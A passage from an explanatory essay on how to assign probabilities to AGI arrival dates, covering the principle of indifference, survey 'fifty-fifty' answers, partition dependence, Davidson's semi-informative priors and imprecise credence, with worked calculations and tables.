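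Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, adds that the two people with different units aren't in the same position, because both know that one person's figure will be sixty times the other's. He also shows that the method fails when there are too many symmetries. If we know only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, there are many equally good ways to relabel the scale, and no probability distribution stays the same under all of them. Jaynes admitted in 1973 that some problems leave so much unspecified that no solution can meet every requirement.

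### Whether some partitions are better than others

A more modest reply is that one partition is often more natural than the others. Great Britain, Ireland and France are three places of roughly the same kind, while "the British Isles" combines two of them. One commenter on *On Having No Clue* suggests judging by complexity. "AGI arrives in the 2040s after a war" adds a condition to "AGI arrives in the 2040s", so it shouldn't count as an equal alternative to it. Schwarz says the principle gives equal probability to propositions that are similar in some respect, and thinks the tricky part is explaining which respect should count.

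For AGI, choosing which possibilities to treat as equally likely is close to choosing a theory of AI progress. A forecaster who thinks that enough computation will produce AGI, but has no idea how much, might give equal weight to each tenfold increase. While effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's data suggested, each year gets equal weight. If growth slows to tenfold a decade, each later year gets a tenth as much. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea would divide the possibilities differently. Both can defend their choices, but neither is reasoning from ignorance any more. Norton adds that even if some fact makes one way of dividing the possibilities the right one, a person might not know that fact either.

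The philosopher Roger White also defends the principle in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010). He argues that the paradoxes arise before anybody mentions probability, so the principle can't be their cause. Applied to the cube factory, his argument starts with two apparent symmetries. We seem to have as much reason to expect a side below 1 cm as one above it, and as much reason to expect a volume between 0 and 1 cubic centimetres as one between 1 and 2. But a side below 1 cm is the same thing as a volume below 1 cubic centimetre, so we would have as much reason to expect a volume between 1 and 2 as one between 1 and 8. That can't be right, since the second range includes the first and much more. White concludes that we were wrong about at least one of the symmetries, even if we can't tell which.

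If he is right, the principle is safe but much less useful, because a person can follow it perfectly and still not know whether her evidence supports every year equally, every rate equally, or neither.

### Ignorance without a probability

Norton accepts the conclusion White finds absurd. He regards the principle of indifference as close to a platitude, because we should believe two possibilities equally if we have no reason to distinguish them. He argues that the mistake is to assume a completely ignorant person has probabilities.

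He illustrates this with a coded message. The number 6 means "sea" in one code book and "not sea" in another. If someone who knows nothing about the facts learns that she had the wrong book, she has no reason to change how strongly she believes message 6. She must therefore believe "sea" and "not sea" equally, and the same goes for every other statement that could be true or false.

Norton's argument resembles the bloxors argument but goes one step further. "Land or sea" can't be less credible than "sea", because it is true whenever "sea" is. For the same reason, "neither land nor sea" can't be more credible than "not sea". Since each statement is as credible as its denial, all four must be equally credible. Repeating the argument gives every uncertain statement the same degree of belief, which Norton calls *I*, for ignorance. This degree can't be one half, or any other probability, because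 "sea" and "land or sea" would then have to be equally probable even in cases where they plainly aren't.

A completely ignorant person would then have the same attitude to AGI by 2030, AGI in the 2030s and AGI never. She avoids the contradictions above because *I* is not a number and nobody can add it up. She also has no price for the $1 ticket and no way to compare the cost of preparing for AGI with the benefit. (Another response keeps probabilities but gives her a range of them instead of one.)

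Norton seems to be right about complete ignorance, but very few people who have heard of AGI are completely ignorant about it. One test is to ask whether AGI is more likely to arrive by the year 3000 than by midnight tonight. On Norton's account, a completely ignorant person has to believe both equally, since both get *I*. Anyone who thinks 3000 is more likely already knows something relevant.

Understanding the question is enough to pass that test. Keynes makes the same point about the book when he says that knowing what "red" means includes knowing that it is one colour among many. A person who understands a question about AGI by 2036 knows that ten years allows more time than four, that people have to build AGI first, and probably that large companies are trying. She may have no idea how to turn this into a number, but she still has some relevant information.

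### What the form of a question reveals

Even someone who doesn't understand a question's subject can often see what kind of question it is. By about 2020, roughly 29 per cent of the yes-or-no questions resolved on Metaculus had come out yes. People tend to ask whether something new will happen before a deadline, and usually it doesn't. On Polymarket, a betting site, 26.7 per cent of resolved markets ended in yes, according to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*. In 2026 the artist Sterling Crispin built a program that bets only on no. It has lost money, presumably because other traders had already allowed for the pattern in their prices.

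These rates depend on how people write questions. Adding "not" to every question on Metaculus would have changed the share that resolved yes from 29 per cent to 71. The rates also change with events. In a few months at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, more than half of the site's questions resolved yes. Still, a forecaster who answered 29 per cent to every question would have had an average Brier score of 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 for someone who always said 50 per cent.

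The Metaculus community scored about the same, 0.207, on 64 questions about AI. The staff compared this with 0.25 and concluded that the forecasts were much better than chance. But if AI questions resolved yes as rarely as the others did, someone who knew only that rate would have done about as well as the community, so 0.25 is probably too easy a benchmark.

"Will AGI arrive by 2036?" is a typical question of this kind, about whether something new will happen before a deadline. Someone who knew only that would have better grounds for answering 29 per cent than 50. But she shouldn't give 29 per cent for every date, because that would again imply that AGI can't arrive between those dates. For each question, she should start from 29 per cent and adjust it according to the deadline.

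### When 50 per cent is defensible

The bloxors answer works best if a coin toss decides which way round to ask the question. Suppose the toss selects either "AGI will arrive by 2036" or its denial, and somebody prints the chosen sentence in a language that our person can't read. If she gives AGI by 2036 a probability *p*, the chance that the printed sentence is true is 0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*), which is 50 per cent for any *p*. She is therefore right to say 50 per cent about the sentence until somebody translates it. After that she has to use *p*, which the coin toss doesn't help her estimate.

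A forecaster can also say 50 per cent because she has weighed what she knows and thinks AGI is about as likely as not to arrive by a given date, as she would if the date were her own median year. In that case, her answer is an estimate like any other, and she should be able to say roughly what would change it.

The quickest way to tell such an estimate from "I don't know" is to ask about other dates. If she says 50 per cent for 2036 but, say, 25 per cent for 2030 and 70 per cent for 2060, she has at least a rough timeline. If she says 50 per cent for every date, her answers, read as probabilities, imply that AGI will arrive either at once or never. She almost certainly doesn't believe that, so her "50 per cent" must mean something other than a probability.

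## What do people mean when they say fifty-fifty?

In the 1990s, psychologists noticed that too many people answered exactly 50 per cent when surveys asked for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, suspected that these respondents had in mind the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people often use to mean that they have no idea.

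In their two studies, the excess of 50 per cent answers appeared when respondents had to come up with a number themselves and disappeared when they chose from a scale that listed the options. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent should give that answer either way. In interviews where people thought aloud while answering, they also used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, found that people answered 50 more often if they were less comfortable with numbers, felt little control over the event, or were asked about a single case rather than how often something happens in a group. AGI is a single event that hardly any survey respondents can control.

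### Typing a number or clicking on a line

In the largest experiment, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (*Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, 2018) asked a representative sample of 5,366 Dutch adults 18 questions about flu, heart disease, death and tomorrow's weather. They randomly assigned people to answer by typing a number, clicking on a line running from 0 to 100, or clicking on a line that then magnified the area around the click.

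Thirteen per cent of the typed answers were exactly 50, compared with 3 per cent of those on the plain line. Most of that difference is an artefact of recording the line to two decimal places, since someone who aimed for the middle might have registered as 50.31. Rounding to whole numbers raised the line's share to 9 per cent, which may still be too low because a slightly careless click at 51 or 52 didn't count as 50. The line therefore reduced the excess of 50s but did not eliminate it.

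It also had little effect on the averages. People put their chance of dying within ten years at 24.0 per cent when they typed and 24.6 per cent when they clicked. For heart disease within five years, the average was higher on the line, at 17.6 per cent against 14.5. If the 50s had been inflating these averages, removing some of them should have lowered the averages.

An earlier comparison of the two formats suggests why it didn't. People who would have answered "fifty-fifty" to an open question seem to click almost anywhere when they see a line. Random clicks between 0 and 100 also average about 50, so these people affect the mean just as much but are harder to spot. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a British study, raises another doubt about sliders. It found that people greatly overestimated the risk of death from the disease, and suggests that for many of them an average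 risk "feels like" the middle of the slider.

The line did improve some answers. In the Dutch survey, people who thought they were likely to catch flu without a vaccination were more likely to get vaccinated in the following months. The correlation was 0.38 among those who used the line and 0.27 among those who typed their answers. For most other questions, the format made no significant difference to how well the answers matched people's health or behaviour.

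### Asking people what they meant

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, used the more direct method of asking people what they meant. They had 1,020 people judge their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, then say whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People who had answered 50 were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Whatever the number, answers from people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to age, illness and visits to specialists, all of which ought to affect a person's chance of dying.

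The Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a large survey of Americans over 50, asks some respondents what they mean by 50 per cent. HRS's *Section P* (2020), its questionnaire on expectations, asks anyone who gives a 50 per cent chance of living to 75 whether they think living and dying are about equally likely or are "just unsure about the chances".

The 2008 survey did the same for a question about whether shares in a mutual fund would rise over the next year. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) reports that 3,399 of the 15,727 respondents answered 50, and that 2,124 of those said they were unsure. That is 62 per cent of the people who answered 50 and between 13 and 14 per cent of all respondents.

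The follow-up may overstate the problem, because its two answers don't exclude each other. Someone could think that shares are as likely to rise as to fall and also be unsure. But Gouret reached a similar figure without asking anybody what they meant. He used an American survey from 1999 to 2001 in which people first gave the lowest and highest amounts that a $1,000 investment might be worth in a year, and then the chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts. A person who says the worst possible result is $600, and then gives only a 50 per cent chance of ending above $500, can't have had a definite forecast in mind. Depending on the wave of the survey, at least 55 to 70 per cent of the 50 per cent answers conflicted with the respondent's earlier answers in this way.

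Of the 1,125 people in the same survey who answered all four questions about the fund, 120 gave the same probability for every amount, much as a person might say 50 per cent for every date. Taken literally, their answers imply that there was no chance the fund would end up between the lowest and highest of the four amounts.

### Equal shares of whatever is on the list

People who are unsure don't always say 50 per cent. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first brings two possibilities to mind (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second brings seven. The answers leaned towards one half with the first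 wording and one seventh with the second.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Robert Clemen found the same thing with explicit lists of categories. They suggest that people begin by giving every category equal probability and then adjust for what they know, but not by enough. This is called *partition dependence*. It resembles applying the principle of indifference, except that people do it unintentionally and usually only partially. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

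Suppose the second column below shows a respondent's considered beliefs about AGI, and the probabilities she gives fall halfway between those beliefs and an equal split among the possible answers. The halfway figure is invented, and the real pull towards an equal split varies with the person and the question. She might be asked four separate yes-or-no questions, or asked to divide 100 per cent among the four periods.

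| AGI arrives | Her belief (%) | Four yes-or-no questions (%) | One question with four periods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 2031–2040 | 20 | 35 | 22.5 |
| 2041–2060 | 30 | 40 | 27.5 |
| Later or never | 40 | 45 | 32.5 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 100 |

Each of her answers moves towards 50 per cent when there are two possibilities and towards 25 when there are four. Her yes-or-no answers add up to 150, so the distortion is easy to see. Her answers to the single question add up to 100 and look like an ordinary forecast, even though her chance of AGI by 2030 has risen from 10 per cent to 17.5. Someone with no opinion at all would answer 50 to each of the separate questions, or 25 for each period in the single question.

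The person who writes the list can therefore change the result without meaning to. If the list showed 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 separately and left the three later periods unchanged, four of the seven categories would fall before 2031. With the same halfway pull, her total for those four years would be about 34 per cent.

### What this does to an average

If 30 per cent of respondents answer 50 because they have no idea, and the other 70 per cent average 10, the survey's mean will be 0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 10 = 22 per cent. That is more than twice the average among people who had an opinion. If the share of unsure 50s were the same as in the 2008 American survey, the mean would be about 15 per cent.

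The distortion always pulls the average towards 50 per cent, so it raises low estimates for near dates and lowers high estimates for distant ones. Suppose 70 per cent of respondents give AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by 2100, and the rest say 50 both times. The survey would report 22 per cent by 2030 and 71 per cent by 2100. It would exaggerate how many people think AGI might come very soon, and how many think it might well not come this century.

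### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to offer "don't know" as an answer. In the example, if everyone with no idea chose it, the mean of the remaining answers would be 10 per cent. But that mean would cover only 70 per cent of the sample, and they probably wouldn't be typical of the whole. In the 2012 study, people with less education and weaker number skills used 50 more often, largely because they more often didn't know. Leaving them out tilts the result towards the views of the better educated. Some people may also say "don't know" to save effort when they do know something relevant. In the American study, people can answer "don't know", but those who can't or won't answer the first three probability questions are not asked the rest.

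A follow-up question keeps the number and adds what the person meant by it, but makes the interview longer. Surveys usually ask it only of people who said exactly 50, so they miss somebody who has no idea and happens to say 40. Gouret found that 35 to 40 per cent of the answers he could identify as uninformative were numbers other than 50, mostly round ones such as 20 or 85. He also found that researchers who removed only the uninformative 50s reached different conclusions about how people weigh risk and return than if they had removed all the uninformative answers.

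Researchers can also adjust for excess 50s afterwards. In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) used the shape of the other answers to estimate how many 50s were excessive, then redistributed them. This can correct the overall distribution, but it doesn't identify which individuals had no idea, so it is little use for explaining who believes what.

Reporting the median takes no extra work, and most AGI surveys already do it for at least some questions, but it only partly corrects the problem. If the informed 70 per cent in the example give answers spread evenly from 0 to 20, their own median is 10. Adding the people who said 50 raises the median to 14, which is much better than the mean of 22 but still too high. If more than half the sample says 50 because they don't know, the median is 50 whatever the others answer.

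The last option is to let people give a range. *Capturing richer information* tested a format in which respondents draw an ellipse on the scale. A wide ellipse shows that they are unsure or that the answer varies. Respondents rated the format 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.5 for overall liking, so it doesn't seem too complicated for a survey. A person with no idea could mark everything from 0 to 100, and nobody would mistake that for a forecast of 50 per cent. But there is no obvious way to average a range of 0 to 100 with one of 5 to 15, and using the midpoints would turn the first person's answer back into 50.

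For AGI, the best compromise seems to be to ask about several dates and include a follow-up question. The follow-up identifies most of the people who say 50 without meaning it, and the other dates some of those who chose a different number.

### Whether AGI surveys have this problem

No AGI survey seems to have asked people who answered 50 per cent whether they thought the outcomes equally likely or were just unsure. No survey seems to have varied the number of time periods offered to measure how much people tend to divide probability equally among them. We therefore don't know how many of the 50 per cent answers in these surveys are real estimates.

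The closest thing to a test is to compare the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions of the survey by Grace and colleagues. Only the fixed-years group had to give probabilities, so only they could type 50 to mean "no idea". This habit can't be the main reason why the two versions disagree, because it would have raised the group's answers for 10 and 20 years, which were lower than the other group's answers imply. But it may have held down their answer for 40 years, when their median probability of HLMI was exactly 50 per cent.

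The fixed-probabilities version doesn't remove the effect of ignorance either. A researcher with no idea when HLMI will arrive still has to type a number of years. The median answers were all round numbers, as one would expect if Alexander is right that people often pick a wait that sounds reasonable.

AI researchers are also better with numbers than most people, which should help, but perhaps not much. Among the more numerate people in the Dutch sample, 10 per cent of the typed answers were still exactly 50, compared with 15 per cent among the rest. When asked to explain their probabilities, the more numerate people chose "no one can know the chances" about half the time.

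The problem is probably worse in surveys of the public. Few people chose "don't know" in the Elon University survey, but its other options were words rather than numbers, so it can't show how many would have typed 50. LEAP gave its panel three categories, slow, moderate and rapid progress, which would pull unsure people towards giving each a third. The experts' averages of 28, 49 and 23 per cent differ enough from equal thirds to rule out a panel that was merely guessing, but the 23 per cent for rapid progress could still be higher than it would have been on a longer list.

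Anyone with the individual answers that Adamczewski reanalysed could run one check without a new survey, by counting how many people in the fixed-years group gave 50 per cent for each of 10, 20 and 40 years.

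## What probability follows from knowing only that AGI has not happened yet?

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 without success, and that alone is some evidence about when it will arrive. Seventy years of failure should lower the very high probabilities that come from giving every hazard rate equal weight, but it is hard to work out by how much.

The main attempt to estimate this probability is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He asks what you could reasonably believe if you had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research and computing power had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He focuses on 2036 because Karnofsky said in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving within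 20 years.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the last *N* days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance was equally likely. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Using the past frequency alone would give 100 per cent, which is far too confident after three sunrises.

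For AGI, a year without it takes the place of a sunrise. Let *p* be the unknown chance of AGI arriving in any one year. The chance of *n* years without AGI is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. The chance of *n* + *m* years without AGI averages 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that AGI stays away for another *m* years when *n* have already passed, and subtracting the result from 1 gives

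chance of AGI within the next *m* years = *m*/(1 + *n* + *m*).

By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failed years, with 24 more to go until the end of 2050. The chance of AGI by then is therefore 24/(1 + 70 + 24), or about 25 per cent. The median wait is 71 years, which matches the rule of thumb that something that has lasted 70 years will probably last about 70 more.

Davidson distrusts that rule of thumb. A building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do. Similarly, ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. It would have put the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without AGI at 1/71, or 1.4 per cent. Today's estimate of 25 per cent is still somewhat too high because of that early optimism.

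### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson replaces the 50 per cent with a *first-trial probability*, *f*, the chance that AGI would arrive in the first year of trying. A simple way to lower *f* is to pretend that the field had failed *b* times and succeeded once before it began. Then *f* = 1/(*b* + 1), so *b* = 1/*f* − 1. Laplace's rule is the case where *b* = 1.

The imaginary failures make high values of *p* less likely from the start, by a factor of (1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹. With this weighting, the average chance of *n* years without AGI becomes *b*/(*b* + *n*), and the same division as before gives

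chance of AGI within the next *m* years = *m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*).

Davidson's central value for *f* is 1/300, which makes *b* 299. The chance of AGI by the end of 2050 is then 24/(299 + 70 + 24), or about 6 per cent. The table applies the formula to other values, with 70 failed years in every row:

| First-trial probability | By 2036 (%) | By 2050 (%) | By 2100 (%) | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
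| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12 | 25 | 51 | 2097 |
| 1/100 | 6 | 12 | 30 | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3095 |

The 70 failures matter much less when *f* is low. Under Laplace's rule they cut the chance for a single year from 1/2 to 1/72, but if the chance starts at 1/300, they cut it only to 1/370. Someone who expected a project to take centuries learns little from seven decades of failure. Davidson also tried counting the imaginary success as half a success, which makes each real failure count double. With *f* at 1/300, this barely changed the result, which depends almost entirely on *f*.

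### Where 1/300 comes from

To choose *f*, Davidson looks at *reference classes*, groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect and whose success rate he can estimate.

| Reference class | What he assumes or finds | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic |
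| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten, with less than half of one expected to succeed within ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | About 1/170 |

He considers the ambitious technologies the most informative class and the conjectures the least, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The 11 technologies are all successes, so the list leaves out fields that tried and failed. He allows for this in his cautious figure by assuming only a 25 per cent chance of success in the first hundred years. The rate for conjectures describes mathematicians working without AI, which has since solved hundreds of open problems. He settles on 1/1000 to 1/100 and says that reasonable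 people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

AGI belongs to many reference classes, so choosing among them is a little like choosing a partition. Reviewers suggested several that Davidson didn't work through, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold. People who disagree about a reference class can at least look up how often such projects succeeded, but there is no such record for deciding whether to give equal weight to years or to rates.

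(Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method with diagrams, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 per cent. His figure is 1/300, and 4 per cent is roughly the chance it gives for AGI by 2036, counting from 2020.)

### Counting research instead of years

Nothing about AGI makes a year the natural length for a trial. Laplace's rule gives a 99 per cent chance of AGI in the first ten years if each trial is a month, and 83 per cent if each is two years. But after 70 years without AGI, switching from years to months raises the rule's figure for 2050 only from 25.3 to 25.5 per cent. Davidson avoids the problem even for the early years by fixing the chance over a period, such as 10 per cent in the first 20 years, and working out *f* from that. If a trial is a month instead of a year, *b*, *n* and *m* all become twelve times larger and the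 answer stays the same.

Defining a trial by something other than time makes far more difference. In Davidson's calculations from 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 if a trial is a calendar year, and 71 per cent if it is one year of work by one researcher. The second figure is higher because AI research has grown so fast that the 16 years after 2020 would contain much more of it than all the years before. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* argues similarly that if the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially, about half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival, so anyone asking now should expect AGI fairly soon.

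Davidson rejects counting each researcher-year as a trial because, if research effort grows exponentially, this puts most of the probability of AGI into a period of about 20 years. It also implies that after a thousand years of growing effort without success, AGI would seem as likely in the next year as it ever had. He instead counts each 1 per cent increase in the total AI research done so far as a trial. This fits the idea that AGI could take ten, a hundred or a thousand times the effort people have already put in.

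With steady exponential growth, every year then contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2014, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11 per cent a year in the two decades before 2019. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many 1 per cent steps as about two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 years without AGI up to 2020 therefore count as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when counting calendar years.

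His third kind of trial is a 1 per cent increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He has to guess how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. Better algorithms halved the computation needed to match AlexNet about five and a half times in seven years, according to measurements that Cotra also used, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. So he treats five doublings of computation as equal to one doubling of research. This gives a 7 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, and 13 per cent if it costs $100 billion. Adding estimates from biology, similar to Cotra's anchors, raised his central figure for computation to 15 per cent.

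### Davidson's estimate for 2036

Davidson gives 30 per cent initial weight to each kind of trial and the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduces the weight of any version under which AGI would probably have arrived before 2020. This gives an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give 1 to 18 per cent for 2036 and 5 to 35 per cent for 2100. Epoch AI puts his figure for 2050 at about 11 per cent.

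Every year without AGI makes it slightly more likely that AGI is impossible. If the alternative is *f* = 1/300 with calendar years, an initial 10 per cent weight on impossibility has grown to only 12 per cent by the end of 2026. The weight rises much more for people who thought AGI would be easy. With *f* = 1/10 and an initial weight of 20 per cent, it reaches 67 per cent by 2020. Davidson finds this implausible, partly because the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist, and so prefers to avoid high values of *f*.

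The 8 per cent is out of date, because it covers 16 years and only ten of them remain. Davidson also calculated that the estimate would fall to 4.6 per cent if AGI had not arrived by 2025. This is the closest his report comes to a current figure, though it relies on his 2021 forecasts of research and spending.

### Whether failure in 1960 counts

A computer from 1960 could not have run anything like AGI, however good the program. AGI's absence that year therefore seems to be almost no evidence about 2026, but the formula gives both years equal weight. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* goes further, denying that there was a clear "first trial" whose probability could tell us about later ones and calling the approach useless.

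One of Davidson's replies is to start counting later. He suggests 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy as much computing power as he thinks a human brain uses. Under Laplace's rule, this raises the chance of AGI by 2050 from 25 per cent to 24/(1 + 26 + 24), or 47 per cent. With *f* at 1/300, the chance rises only from 6 to 7 per cent, because the early failures had little effect on the estimate.

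The count could also start much earlier, since people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Counting every year equally since 5000 BC would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2 per cent. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson weights each year by its technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as about 139 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated from 2020, falls only from 4 to 3 per cent.

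Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that success in the first few years is almost impossible. If he keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25 per cent, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 with two achievements and 6.9 with a hundred, because the probability removed from the early years moves to later ones. He concludes that the trials are a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need, and that other sensible ways would change his answer by less than a factor of two. He admits that his argument for this isn't conclusive, but it answers the commenter's objection to treating research as a series of trials. It doesn't help him choose *f*, and moving *f* from 1/1000 to 1/100 changes the chance for 2036 about sixfold. He has no better way to choose it than the reference classes.

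Nobody has shown that the method would have worked in the past. Davidson suggests testing whether its probabilities would have been well calibrated for the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he did not do this.

### Evidence the method leaves out

The method ignores what AI systems can do. Someone in the isolation Davidson imagines would give the same probability whether the best AI of 2026 could barely play draughts or had solved a Millennium Prize problem. He left this evidence out because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust for whatever else they know.

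In 2021 he thought the probability for the next few years should be adjusted downwards, because AI was not close to running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research, and he didn't expect it to get there in that time. By November 2026 METR had found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so the same kind of evidence now supports earlier dates. The 4.6 per cent figure is not a sound forecast because it leaves out all this direct evidence.

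The starting point is still useful for working out how strong the direct evidence has to be. In the formula, the odds of AGI within *m* years are *m* to (*b* + *n*). With *f* at 1/300, the odds of AGI by 2036 are 10 to 369, or about 1 to 37. To raise the probability to 50 per cent, the evidence as a whole has to be about 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't, because evidence multiplies the odds by this ratio.

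| First-trial probability | Starting chance by 2036 (%) | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12 | Already above | 7 | 64 |
| 1/300 | 2.6 | 4 | 37 | 332 |
| 1/1000 | 0.9 | 12 | 107 | 962 |

A likelihood ratio of 37 requires strong but not extraordinary evidence. A result would provide it if it had a 74 per cent chance of happening in a world about to get AGI and a 2 per cent chance in a world that wasn't. But results from the same few models overlap, so multiplying their ratios together would count some evidence twice. Growth in computation would also be counted twice if the starting probability already included it.

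Sceptics can use the table as well. Someone who starts from 1/300 and now gives AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2036 must think that everything AI has achieved is only about four times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it is not. She can defend this only if she believes that success on benchmarks and in mathematics has little to do with AGI, or something similar.

### What seventy years of failure can support

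Under Davidson's method, the long record of failed attempts to build AGI does little to justify a very low probability, though people sometimes argue from it that AGI must be far off. For the chance by 2036 to be 1 per cent, *b* + *n* has to be 990, so *b* has to be 920. A person with that view would have said in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 920 years. Her low probability comes almost entirely from that initial expectation rather than from the failures since, so she needs to defend the expectation.

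The record of failure counts against high probabilities. With calendar-year trials since 1956 and one imaginary success, the chance of AGI by 2036 can't exceed 10/(70 + 10), or 12.5 per cent, whatever the value of *f*. A person who says 50 per cent because she doesn't know needs either other evidence or a different way of counting trials. She could get 50 per cent from Laplace's rule by starting in 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That leaves nine failed years, and 10/(1 + 9 + 10) is one half. But she would have to explain why the earlier decades don't count, and why AGI had an even chance of arriving in the transformer's first year.

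## Can ignorance be a range of probabilities instead of one number?

Two people can both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, even though one has far more evidence than the other. The first has a coin that came up heads in half of its last hundred tosses. The second has a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, and doesn't know which side the bend favours. Neither has a reason to expect heads more than tails.

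Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its *weight*. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, he wrote, but either way we have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014)). Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 could have a lot of evidence or very little. She can make clear which by saying how firmly she holds the number, or by giving a range instead.

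### One number and its resilience

The less we expect new evidence to move a credence, the more *resilient* it is, a term from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Under Laplace's rule from the previous section, the bent coin's owner starts with a 50 per cent credence in heads, which rises to 67 per cent after one head and 80 per cent after three. For the coin that has already landed heads 50 times and tails 50 times, the credence rises from 50 per cent to only 50.5 per cent after one more head and 51.4 per cent after three.

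A forecaster could say, "50 per cent by 2036, and I'm 80 per cent sure that after a year's study I'd say something between 40 and 60." Another with much less evidence might give a range of 10 to 90. Each forecaster's possible future credences must still average 50 per cent, so resilience describes how far her estimate might move, not in which direction.

She should also say what kind of evidence she has in mind. After a thousand tosses of a coin, a credence is resilient to the next toss, but not to news that somebody has swapped the coin. Kokotajlo's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, for example, was not very resilient to the sort of company data that METR published.

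Resilience makes no difference to the value of a single bet. Both coin owners should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Many people would still rather bet on the coin they know. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this preference with an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they simply want the better chance of winning, the first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both.

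A range of probabilities fits these preferences. The chance of blue is somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case compares 1/3 for red with 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" with 1/3 for "not blue", and so prefers red and "not red". But people may have these preferences for other reasons, such as suspecting that whoever offers a bet knows something about the urn. Some experiments have also found the preferences to be less common than economists thought.

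### A committee of forecasters

Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce are among the best-known defenders of *imprecise credence*, which represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions. The set is like a committee in which each member has complete and consistent probabilities. The person thinks one thing is more likely than another only if every member does. When she learns something, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

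Take the three earlier ways of spreading probability over waits of one to a hundred years. Someone who sees no reason to choose between them could put all three on her committee:

| Equal weight over | By 2036 (%) | By 2050 (%) | From 2037 to 2050 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 9 | 23 | 14 |
| Logarithm of the wait | 50 | 69 | 19 |
| Hazard rates | 92 | 97 | 5 |
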